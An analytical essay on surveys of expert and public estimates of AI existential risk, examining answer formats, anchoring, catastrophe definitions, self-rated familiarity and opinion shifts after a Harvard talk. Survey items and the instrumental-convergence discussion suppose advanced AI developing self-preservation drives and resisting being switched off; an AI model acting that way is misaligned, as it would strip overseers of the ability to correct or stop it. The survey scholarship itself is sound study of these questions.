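The experiment gave respondents examples of other risks and changed the answer format at the same time, so it can't show which of the two changed the estimates. The examples may have acted as an anchor. Someone who has just read the odds of being killed by lightning may feel that the end of humanity has to be rarer than that, even though those odds have no bearing on the risk from AI. The format may also matter without any examples. In a percentage box, the smallest numbers that come to mind are 0 and 1, and anything between them needs a decimal point. In the "1 in X" format, respondents can make the risk ten times smaller by adding a zero.

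Critics of ESPAI have used this result to ask whether researchers who write 5% really mean something tiny. Grace has several replies:

- Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1. It is hard to see how they would end up at 5.
- Many respondents gave much higher answers than 5%. If 5% means less than 1%, what do 10% and 50% mean?
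- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it turned out to be common, the lower answers wouldn't automatically be the more reliable ones.
- If thinking about rare events made people slash their estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower numbers, and they don't.

She concedes that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might stand for small fractions of a percent. Replacing them with such fractions would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

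Her first two replies are strong against the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and round it badly. They are weaker against the explanation that most people have no number in mind until someone asks for one. A person might think only that the end of humanity is unlikely but can't be ruled out. They might write 5 in a percentage box, but 1 in 10 million after reading about lightning. Neither answer would misreport their belief, because it was never that precise.

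The high answers are harder to explain this way, since a researcher who writes 50% doesn't mean that something is very unlikely. (A few may mean "I have no idea", which people often express as fifty-fifty.) So the "1 in X" format is unlikely to lower the whole distribution of researchers' answers by a factor of a million. It could plausibly lower many of the answers between 1% and 10%, including the median.

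It is unknown whether the wording of the question affects AI researchers' answers in the same way, because Karger and colleagues tested college graduates. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but think that technical knowledge and training with numbers may weaken it. Grace's last reply, about people who have thought a lot about AI risk, is the weakest of the four, because existing worry may have led those people to think about the risk in the first place.

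A future round of ESPAI could settle much of this by asking a random subset of respondents to answer in the "1 in X" format, and showing the lightning example to only some of that subset. Until then, the 5% median is good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk when asked in percentages, but weaker evidence of the risk's size.

### What researchers mention without a prompt

Any question about extinction makes people consider a possibility they might not otherwise have thought about. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint by critics of effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good. The critics say the movement's focus on speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

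A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "our survey suggests not". The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and 3.4% of them, or about 126, mentioned existential risk, which ranked sixteenth among the topics. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

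Some related answers fell under other topics, with 4.0% under alignment and control and 1.0% under disempowerment. The shares for all topics add up to about 137%, so some answers counted under more than one. These three topics together therefore cover at most 8.4% of the answers, which is a small minority but not far behind the most common worry.

The low figure for existential risk in the UCL survey is weaker evidence of low concern than it seems, because the survey asked an open question about respondents' greatest worry. Most people write down one or two worries, so nearly every topic gets a low figure. Only 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 3.8% inequality. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,345 respondents instead rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or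 extreme concern, and 71% said the same about AI worsening economic inequality.

ESPAI's respondents also put everyday harms first. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by how many respondents thought they deserved extreme concern, false information came first, and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh. So the researchers whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% to 10% would probably have answered the UCL question much as the UCL researchers did.

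People's worries don't follow their estimates of harm very closely even when the same panel gives both. In the Delphi study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth when everyone picked their three top concerns, but only twentieth by expected severity. (Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, which may explain some of the difference.)

A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Researchers who took their own 5% at face value and worried about things in proportion to expected deaths would have put existential risk near the top of their concerns. Judging by the UCL result, most of them don't do both. They may worry more about what is near and likely, as most people do, or they may not put much trust in their own number. Answers to the open-ended question can't show which explanation is right. Karanam says the answers are valuable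 for what they reveal about researchers' current perceptions, not for their power to predict.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study's finding about 18 of 24 AI risks depends heavily on its definition of a catastrophe. Under that definition, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy is enough, even without a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did over $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people.

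The probability that at least one of several events happens can be much higher than the probability of the worst one. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI-enabled cyberattacks cost more than $100 billion by 2030, a 3% chance that they wreck democratic institutions, and a 0.1% chance that they kill a million people. If a catastrophe means any of these events, and they are mutually exclusive, the expert's estimate for a catastrophe is 13.1%, with only 0.1 percentage points coming from the chance of a million deaths.

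This helps explain the individual results. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false or misleading information. Hardly anyone thinks misinformation has a 12.8% chance of killing a million people within five years, but it could plausibly do severe damage to democracy.

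The study acknowledges that its thresholds for different kinds of harm may not represent equally bad outcomes, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. It also says that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line. For comparison, it cites the 2022 tournament and another forecasting exercise, where the estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Differences between the forecasters may explain some of the gap, but raising the threshold 800-fold and leaving out purely financial disasters must account for a good part of it.

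It would also be wrong to combine the 18 results. If 18 independent events each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The risks aren't independent, so the separate estimates don't show that the experts consider an AI catastrophe by 2030 almost certain. The same cyberattack could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and under competition between developers. The experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the study warns readers not to infer that it is high.

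### Conditions and answer boxes

Some questions ask people to assume something about the world first. The organisers of the Harvard event adapted ESPAI's general version, but added a parenthesis telling respondents to assume that AI development goes on largely unimpeded. This assumption excludes futures in which governments or AI companies hold development back, which most people would expect to be safer.

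If $u$ is the probability that development goes on unimpeded, a person's overall estimate is

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = u \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{unimpeded}) + (1-u) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{impeded})$$

Someone who thinks the risk is 20% without intervention and 4% with it, and who considers intervention as likely as not, should answer 12% in ESPAI and 20% in the Harvard survey, even though their opinion is the same.

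The Delphi study suggests how much a condition can change an estimate, because its experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carry on as they are, and in the other they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and that from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. Only five risks stayed above 10%. The scenario didn't specify the efforts, so one expert may have imagined a global treaty and another some extra testing. Rating the scenarios side by side may also have encouraged experts to give them different estimates.

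A halving is still much too small to explain the gap between Harvard and ESPAI. The median answer before the Harvard event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers who got ESPAI's general version. If someone puts the risk at 50% when development is unimpeded, the formula gives an overall estimate of at least $0.5u$. An overall estimate of 5% would then require $u$ to be at most 10%, meaning they are at least 90% sure that somebody will hold AI development back. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the condition as only one of several likely reasons for the gap. The others are a different and self-selected audience, the two years between the surveys, and the answer boxes.

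Asking respondents to pick a range can affect the results because researchers have to convert each range to a number to calculate a mean. They usually take the midpoint, so an answer of 40% to 60% becomes 50%. This distorts answers little in the middle of the scale but can distort them a lot at the bottom. If the lowest range were 0% to 10%, someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and someone who thinks it is 9% would both count as 5%. The survey would then miss nearly all the disagreement between superforecasters and AI researchers.

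The number of options can also matter. The Delphi experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no opinion who divided it evenly would give each level 20%, which is close to the study's highest results for catastrophe. This doesn't show that the experts had no opinion, and many of the 24 risks came out well below 20%. ESPAI's question on long-run outcomes also had five options, but AI researchers' median for the worst one was 5%, well below the 20% of an even split.

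### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a wrong result from a careful question because it misdescribed the answers. In 2025 it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

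The institute had actually asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the one that came closest, because people may disagree then about which one did. The advantage is that someone can count the votes. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

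Suppose an expert thinks there is only a 5% chance that progress will really be rapid. If it is, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway, because they are impressed by whatever AI can do by then. Her prediction for the share of votes should be

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 23.5\%$$

An expert who thought the rapid scenario had a 5% chance, less than a quarter of what the first report implied, could have given almost exactly the panel's average answer of 23%. Other experts could have given the same answer while thinking the chance was well above 5%. Nobody can work out the probability from the vote share without knowing how each expert expected the panel to vote.

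Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Choosing a scenario as the closest match is still a weaker claim than saying it will come true, since the closest of three descriptions can be wrong in many details.

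## Do people who say they know the arguments give higher estimates?

People who say they know the arguments give somewhat higher estimates, judging by the one large survey that recorded both familiarity and probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 ESPAI, AI researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Those who had thought little about them gave a median of 5%. Field found a link in the same direction, but measured agreement with statements instead of probabilities. The organisers of the Harvard event found no significant link between what attendees had heard or read beforehand and their answers before the talk.

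All three results rest on people's own accounts of what they knew, and the three surveys asked about different kinds of knowledge.

### What people rate when they rate their own knowledge

Field asked respondents to rate their familiarity with each term on a five-step scale: "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well". Four terms came from AI safety: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed). Another four came from machine learning and ranged from the very basic ("machine learning algorithms") to the specialised (Markov random fields).

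Asking about specific terms leaves less room for vague answers, but it measures whether people know a name. Someone can understand that a robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off without having met the phrase "instrumental convergence". In Field's results, 63% of respondents had never heard of that term or had only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents accepted something close to the thesis while knowing no more than its name. Conversely, a few people may have claimed to know the term because they recognised "convergence", a common word in machine learning for training that has settled down.

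Grace and colleagues instead asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This question doesn't show which impacts they had thought about. The 10.3% who answered "a great deal" could include researchers who have spent years worrying about mass unemployment but have never come across the alignment problem. People also judge "a lot" by the standards of those around them, so respondents in different departments might give different answers after the same few hours of thought.

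The Harvard question is the most relevant because it mentions the arguments. Respondents rated how much they had heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, from "Nothing at all" to "Expert level". People can hear an argument without understanding it, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that these self-ratings may not match what people objectively know. The organisers also asked the question only after the event, so someone who arrived thinking she had read a moderate amount may have rated herself differently after an hour of arguments that were new to her.

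At least one survey before Field's had measured familiarity with AI safety, although Field writes that none had. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 15% of machine-learning researchers called themselves very familiar with AI safety and only 3% said they were not familiar with it at all, as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports. Zhang and colleagues defined the field broadly, as work on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Under that definition, someone who makes image classifiers harder to fool would count as familiar. The broad definition probably explains much of the gap between their 3% and Field's 63%.

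#### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Psychologists can check self-rated knowledge by asking people how familiar they are with a list of terms, some of them invented. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning did this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) with financial terms, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms. In another of their experiments, an easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable, and they then claimed to be familiar with more non-existent places than people who had taken a hard quiz.

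Researchers can also compare self-ratings with test scores. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan pooled many such comparisons in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014) and found an average correlation of about 0.29 between how well people thought they performed and how well they did. The correlation was higher when people rated something specific, which is a reason to ask about single terms.

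Field's list contained no invented terms, so nobody can tell how much his respondents overclaimed. Two of his results are weak evidence against widespread overclaiming. Claims of fair or good knowledge fell as the terms became more specialised, from 47% for the alignment problem to 23% for scalable oversight, 21% for instrumental convergence and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition. People who claimed to know every term well would have produced a flatter pattern. Safety researchers also claimed the most knowledge of the safety terms but slightly less knowledge of machine learning than others did, which a general tendency to overclaim wouldn't explain.

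Errors in self-ratings don't necessarily exaggerate the link between knowledge and worry. If the errors have nothing to do with people's opinions, they hide part of the link:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times r_{\text{self-rating, knowledge}}$$

If self-ratings correlate 0.5 with real knowledge and their errors are unrelated to worry, a true correlation of 0.46 between knowledge and worry would show up as 0.23. But the errors could depend on opinion. People who feel strongly about AI risk may also feel well informed about it, so a survey could find a link between worry and self-rated knowledge even if worried people knew no more than anyone else.

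### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. In the published breakdown, 66.3% were academic researchers, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were AI safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages fit a total of 86 people (57, 14, 8 and 7), not 111, probably because only 87 respondents reached the last third of the questionnaire. The occupations of the other 25 or so respondents are therefore unknown.

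Field used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to extract the main objections from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had put the standard arguments to AI experts. Field then turned the nine most common objections into statements for respondents to rate. The table shows what respondents thought of the statements before they read a short passage about AI. The last three columns are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and "AGI" means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

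| Statement (shortened) | Agree, all respondents | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
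| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

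(Oddly, people in industry rejected the idea that safety work wastes time more firmly than the safety researchers did.)

Field found that people who agreed with one sceptical statement tended to agree with others, and concluded that experts fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. These correlations can't establish that there are two camps, because they would look the same if researchers were spread evenly along a single scale from unworried to worried.

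Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those with fair or good knowledge of scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those who did not. Field concludes from results like these that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

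The paper's abstract overstates the experts' unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence. It says that only 21% "had heard of" the concept, but 21% is the share who claimed to know it fairly well or well. Another 63% had at most heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it.

#### How strong is the link?

Squaring the correlation of −0.23 shows that about 5% of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated was linearly associated with how well they knew instrumental convergence. Someone whose familiarity was one standard deviation above average would typically score 0.27 points lower on the five-point scale than someone with average familiarity. Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the paper's diagram of related beliefs leaves out any correlation weaker than 0.25.

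With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone if it was the only one Field looked at. But four safety terms and the five statements in his two camps make twenty possible pairs. Only some of the pairs were statistically significant, and about one in twenty would be even if familiarity had nothing to do with opinion.

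The comparison about turning AIs off sounds more impressive than a correlation of −0.23, but it is based on few people. If all 111 respondents answered, the percentages fit 4 of the 26 people who knew scalable oversight and 35 of the 85 who didn't. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty or sixty. The gap between the 29% and 41% who saw future AIs as tools would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, and the 29% is about seven people.

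The safety researchers strongly affect this comparison. All nine of their averages in the table are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so seven of them must have rated the statements. Their answers about turning AIs off add up to nine points. Since the lowest possible answer is 1, none of the seven can have answered higher than 3, so none agreed. If all seven were among the 26 people who knew scalable oversight, then 4 of the other 19 agreed, or 21%, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. That gap is still sizeable, but chance would produce one as large about one time in ten.

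The same seven people could account for most of the correlation of −0.23. Suppose familiarity and opinion were completely unrelated among everyone else. The seven would still create a correlation of roughly

$$r \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta x\,\Delta y}{s_x s_y} = \frac{0.059 \times 2.6 \times (-1.67)}{1.3 \times 1.19} \approx -0.17$$

Here $p$ is their share of the sample (7 out of 111), $\Delta x$ is how much more familiar with instrumental convergence they were than everyone else, $\Delta y$ is how much lower they scored on "overstated", and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the two answers. The figures for "overstated" come from the published table, but those for familiarity are guesses based on the published percentages and the assumption that nearly all the safety researchers knew the term well. Anyone with the individual answers could avoid these guesses by recalculating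 the correlation without the seven.

A much weaker correlation in that recalculation would show that the survey provides little evidence about ordinary AI researchers, who are the people Field hopes to inform. It wouldn't show that the arguments persuade no one. If the seven went into safety research because the arguments had convinced them, leaving them out would remove the clearest cases of persuasion.

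#### Overstated compared with what?

Field didn't ask respondents for a probability, so the survey can't show that people who know the terms give higher estimates. The statement "Catastrophic risks are overstated" is about other people's claims. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might agree with it after hearing a prominent figure say 50%, or disagree with it after hearing colleagues call the subject science fiction.

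Respondents seem to have distinguished between whether the risks deserve concern and whether they are overstated. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since those respondents may think the risks are real but that people exaggerate them.

### Researchers who had thought about it

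The ESPAI figures are better suited to this question because Grace and colleagues collected actual probabilities and had far more respondents. The median was 5% among those who had thought little about the subject, the same as among everyone who answered the general version of the survey question.

The medians of 5% and 9% may exaggerate the difference in opinion, as may the jump from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. Hardly anyone answers exactly 9%, so roughly half of those who had thought a lot must have given 10% or more, compared with about 47% of the whole sample.

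The other question was about the long-run outcome of machines outperforming people at everything. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad result. For an extremely good result, the median was 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among the rest.

A table in the same appendix seems to show a much larger difference, with researchers who had thought a lot about AI far more pessimistic than those who had thought little. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. For an extremely good outcome, the corresponding shares were 41% and 68%.

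The 71% can't be right. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median would be above 10%, but Grace and colleagues report a median of 5%. The 71% also doesn't fit the results for the whole sample. The two percentages would amount to about 1,000 people, given that 1,113 respondents had thought a lot and 621 had thought little. Only 38% of the full sample of 2,704, or about 1,030 people, gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, so almost none of the remaining 970 or so respondents could have done so.

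Someone most likely swapped the 41% and the 71%. After swapping them back, 41% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The share among the remaining respondents is then about 37%, between the two groups, as one would expect. The shares for an extremely good outcome become 71% and 68%.

The corrected seven-point gap for extremely bad outcomes is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The three-point gap for extremely good outcomes could easily be chance. Researchers who have thought more about the subject therefore seem to consider an extremely bad outcome slightly more likely, but an extremely good one no less likely. Most of them still gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of no more than 10%.

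### The Harvard audience and the public

At the Harvard event, 89 people filled in both questionnaires. Ten called themselves experts, 32 had heard or read a great deal about the arguments, 31 a moderate amount and 15 a little. Only one had heard nothing, so the survey could compare well-informed people with slightly informed ones, but not with people new to the subject.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant correlation between prior exposure and the estimates people gave before the talk, and concludes that all the groups arrived with similar views. The sample of 89 is too small to support that conclusion. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 in either direction to be significant. If the true correlation between exposure and worry were 0.23, the same size as Field's, a survey this small would still find no significant correlation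 about four times in ten.

The paper doesn't report the correlation it found, so it is unclear how strong a link the result rules out. If the correlation was 0.10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.30 and include a link as strong as Field's. If it was zero or negative, the interval would end just below 0.23. Either way, the Harvard data are hard to reconcile with a strong link, at least among people interested enough to attend a talk on the subject.

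Polls of the public offer less evidence. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered US voters, in which the third who said they had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. This finding is about familiarity with the technology, since trying a chatbot doesn't teach anyone the argument about instrumental convergence. The pattern also doesn't extend to researchers. Grace and colleagues point out that their own respondents knew AI very well but were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

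The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys of who names AI without a prompt can't show whether people who know the arguments give higher estimates. Otto explains that people count as aware only if they place AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction within the next 100 years. A philosopher who had read every argument and rejected them all would count as unaware. Because this measure of awareness already depends on how likely people think the event is, it would almost automatically correlate with their risk estimates. Otto also calls the method rough, since some participants evidently don't take the questions seriously.

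### Does knowing machine learning have the opposite effect?

Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. A sceptic could use this to argue the reverse of Field's conclusion, that people fear AI because they don't know how it works.

Many AI researchers believe something like that. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. "To a large extent" was the answer of 44%, and another 11% said "almost entirely". Only 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". (The question didn't say whose concerns it meant, and many respondents may have been thinking of the public.)

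Comments from Field's respondents suggest what they think worried people have misunderstood. One wrote that large language models lack intrinsic motivations or objectives, and that intelligence and autonomy are separate things. Another thought the current approach doesn't lead to general AI. Others accepted that AI is dangerous but named different dangers, such as companies using it unethically, or slow damage to society from fake news and inequality. Learning the definition of instrumental convergence wouldn't resolve these disagreements about what AI is like and which harms matter. For example, someone who believes that AI systems won't have goals can fully understand the thesis and still consider it irrelevant.

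Those who worry have a reply, which Field puts in terms borrowed from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Engineers tend to reason from the systems they have in front of them, while people with a more philosophical approach reason about what very advanced systems would be like. Detailed knowledge of today's systems helps less with the second kind of question. (The comment about language models having no objectives also looks weaker than it did, now that companies run them as agents that pursue tasks on their own.)

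The makeup of the sample may explain this pattern. The safety researchers were the most worried group, and most of them came from a single fellowship. If they also happened to know less about Markov random fields, they could have produced this correlation in the same way as the other one.

ESPAI provides a rough check on whether technical expertise lowers estimates, using citations as a measure of standing in the field. Grace and colleagues found that 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59.0% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with over 10,000. This suggests that deep knowledge of AI research does not dispel the worry. Concern was slightly less common among researchers with long experience, at 51.4% of those with at least ten years in their current field and 48.0% of those with at least twenty, though a difference between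 generations could explain this as well as anything they learned.

### Why would knowledge and worry go together?

If the modest link in ESPAI is real, it may be because the arguments persuade people who encounter them, which is the explanation Field prefers. It fits some of the details. For example, people who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising very capable AI, were less confident about turning AI off.

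But worry could just as easily lead people to learn the arguments. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people who think a lot about the subject may do so because they are concerned. This alone can produce a large gap. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers are already worried about AI, and 60% of them read the arguments, compared with 20% of the other 70. If reading changes nobody's mind, there will be 32 readers, 18 of them worried, and 68 non-readers, 12 of them worried. In a survey, 56% of readers would be worried, compared with only 18% of non-readers, and someone could easily mistake this for evidence that reading tripled the level of concern.

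Career choices can have the same effect on a larger scale. Someone who thinks AI may well end humanity has a reason to become a safety researcher, and will then learn the vocabulary at work. Someone equally worried who was planning to build AI systems might decide against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career selection as one reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. Because people's opinions affect which jobs they take, and therefore what they learn, a survey that mixes safety specialists with other researchers will show a link between familiarity and higher estimates even if no argument has changed anyone's estimate.

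People also pick up opinions and vocabulary from the same friends and colleagues. A student who joins a reading group on AI safety will soon know what coherent extrapolated volition is, and may come to share the group's estimates mainly because people she respects hold them. Background can matter as much as thought. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% among those from North America and Europe. That gap is slightly larger than the one between researchers who had thought a lot and those who had thought little.

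The terms Field asked about could help distinguish persuasion from social influence. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect trouble from advanced AI, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what a well-designed AI should aim at. If people worry because the arguments persuaded them, worry should be much more strongly associated with knowing the first term than with knowing the second. If they worry because they belong to a particular circle, knowing the second term should predict worry at least as well, because few people outside that circle have heard of it. The sample of 111 is too small for this test, since only about nine respondents claimed to know coherent extrapolated volition even fairly well, but adding two questions to a survey the size of ESPAI would make it possible.

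Each of these explanations probably applies to some respondents, but researchers can't tell the proportions from a survey that questions people only once. Persuasion is the easiest to study separately, because researchers can give people the arguments and then ask them again. Field did this with short readings and found no significant change, while the Harvard audience's estimates rose after the event, and rose most among people who had heard little about the subject before.

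## Does hearing the arguments change people's estimates?

People usually give somewhat higher estimates after hearing or reading a case that AI could end humanity. The Harvard audience's average rose by six percentage points in about an hour, and online volunteers' estimates in an earlier study rose by seven points after a single news article or video. People who already hold considered views change their estimates much less. When sceptical forecasters and worried specialists argued with each other for two months in 2023, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

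### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event, on 11 March 2026, was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of MIRI, summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that large language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

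Attendees answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event. The main one was ESPAI's general question, with the added assumption that AI development continues largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered before the talk and 113 after it. The main results cover the 89 people whose before and after answers Kestin and Soares could match.

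The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That 20-point rise overstates how much the typical attendee's estimate changed, since 54 of the 89 (61%) chose the same range both times. The mean, which they calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

As with ESPAI's rise from 5% to 10%, a small shift in answers could move the median a long way, because the next midpoint above 50% is 70%. If nearly half of the audience had already chosen a range above 40–60%, one or two people changing their minds could have raised the median from 50% to 70%. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher grew from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people.

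The ranges also hide some changes and exaggerate others. A respondent who moved from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged, while one who moved from 59% to 61% counts as having risen by 20 points.

How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they said they had already heard or read about the arguments. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change (points) | Published likelihood ratio |
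|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 | 512:1 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 | 18:1 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 | 13:1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 4:1 |
| All matched | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 | 3,734:1 |

(The bottom row includes one person who had heard nothing at all. The totals only add up if that person moved up.)

Of the 15 respondents who had heard a little beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. If prior exposure made no difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in fifty.

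Before the talk, people's estimates had no significant correlation with their prior exposure to the subject. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, because the people who had read least had raised their estimates most. If the organisers had surveyed people only after the talk, they would have concluded that people who know the arguments give lower estimates.

### Where the 512 to 1 comes from

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Kestin and Soares compared the hypothesis that people who move are equally likely to go up or down with whichever hypothesis fits the observed split best. If $k$ of the $n$ people who moved went up, the ratio is

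$$\frac{\hat p^{\,k}(1-\hat p)^{\,n-k}}{0.5^{\,n}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{k}{n}$$

All nine newcomers who changed their estimates raised them, so the best-fitting hypothesis is that newcomers who change their estimates always raise them. The probability of that result is 1 under this hypothesis and 0.5⁹ if increases and decreases are equally likely, so the ratio is 2⁹, or 512. Two experts changed their estimates, both downward, so their ratio is 2², or 4. The same formula gives the other ratios in the table.

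These ratios overstate the evidence because the rival hypothesis was chosen to fit the answers. Nobody would have predicted before the talk that every newcomer who changed their estimate would raise it. A hypothesis chosen this way can never do worse than even odds. Two fair coins land the same way up half the time, and whenever they do, this method gives odds of 4:1 against their being fair. The experts' 4:1 is therefore no evidence of a trend, and Kestin and Soares themselves call the evidence weak.

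A fairer comparison would treat every chance of moving up, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible beforehand. The newcomers' ratio then falls from 512 to about 51, the experts' from 4 to 1.3, and the whole audience's from 3,734 to about 588. That is still strong evidence that the audience's answers rose, but it doesn't show why, since politeness towards the speaker and a good argument would both push answers up. The ratios also don't measure the size of the effect, because the formula ignores everyone whose answer stayed the same, so nine people moving up out of 1,500 would also give 512:1.

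### Other reasons the audience might have moved

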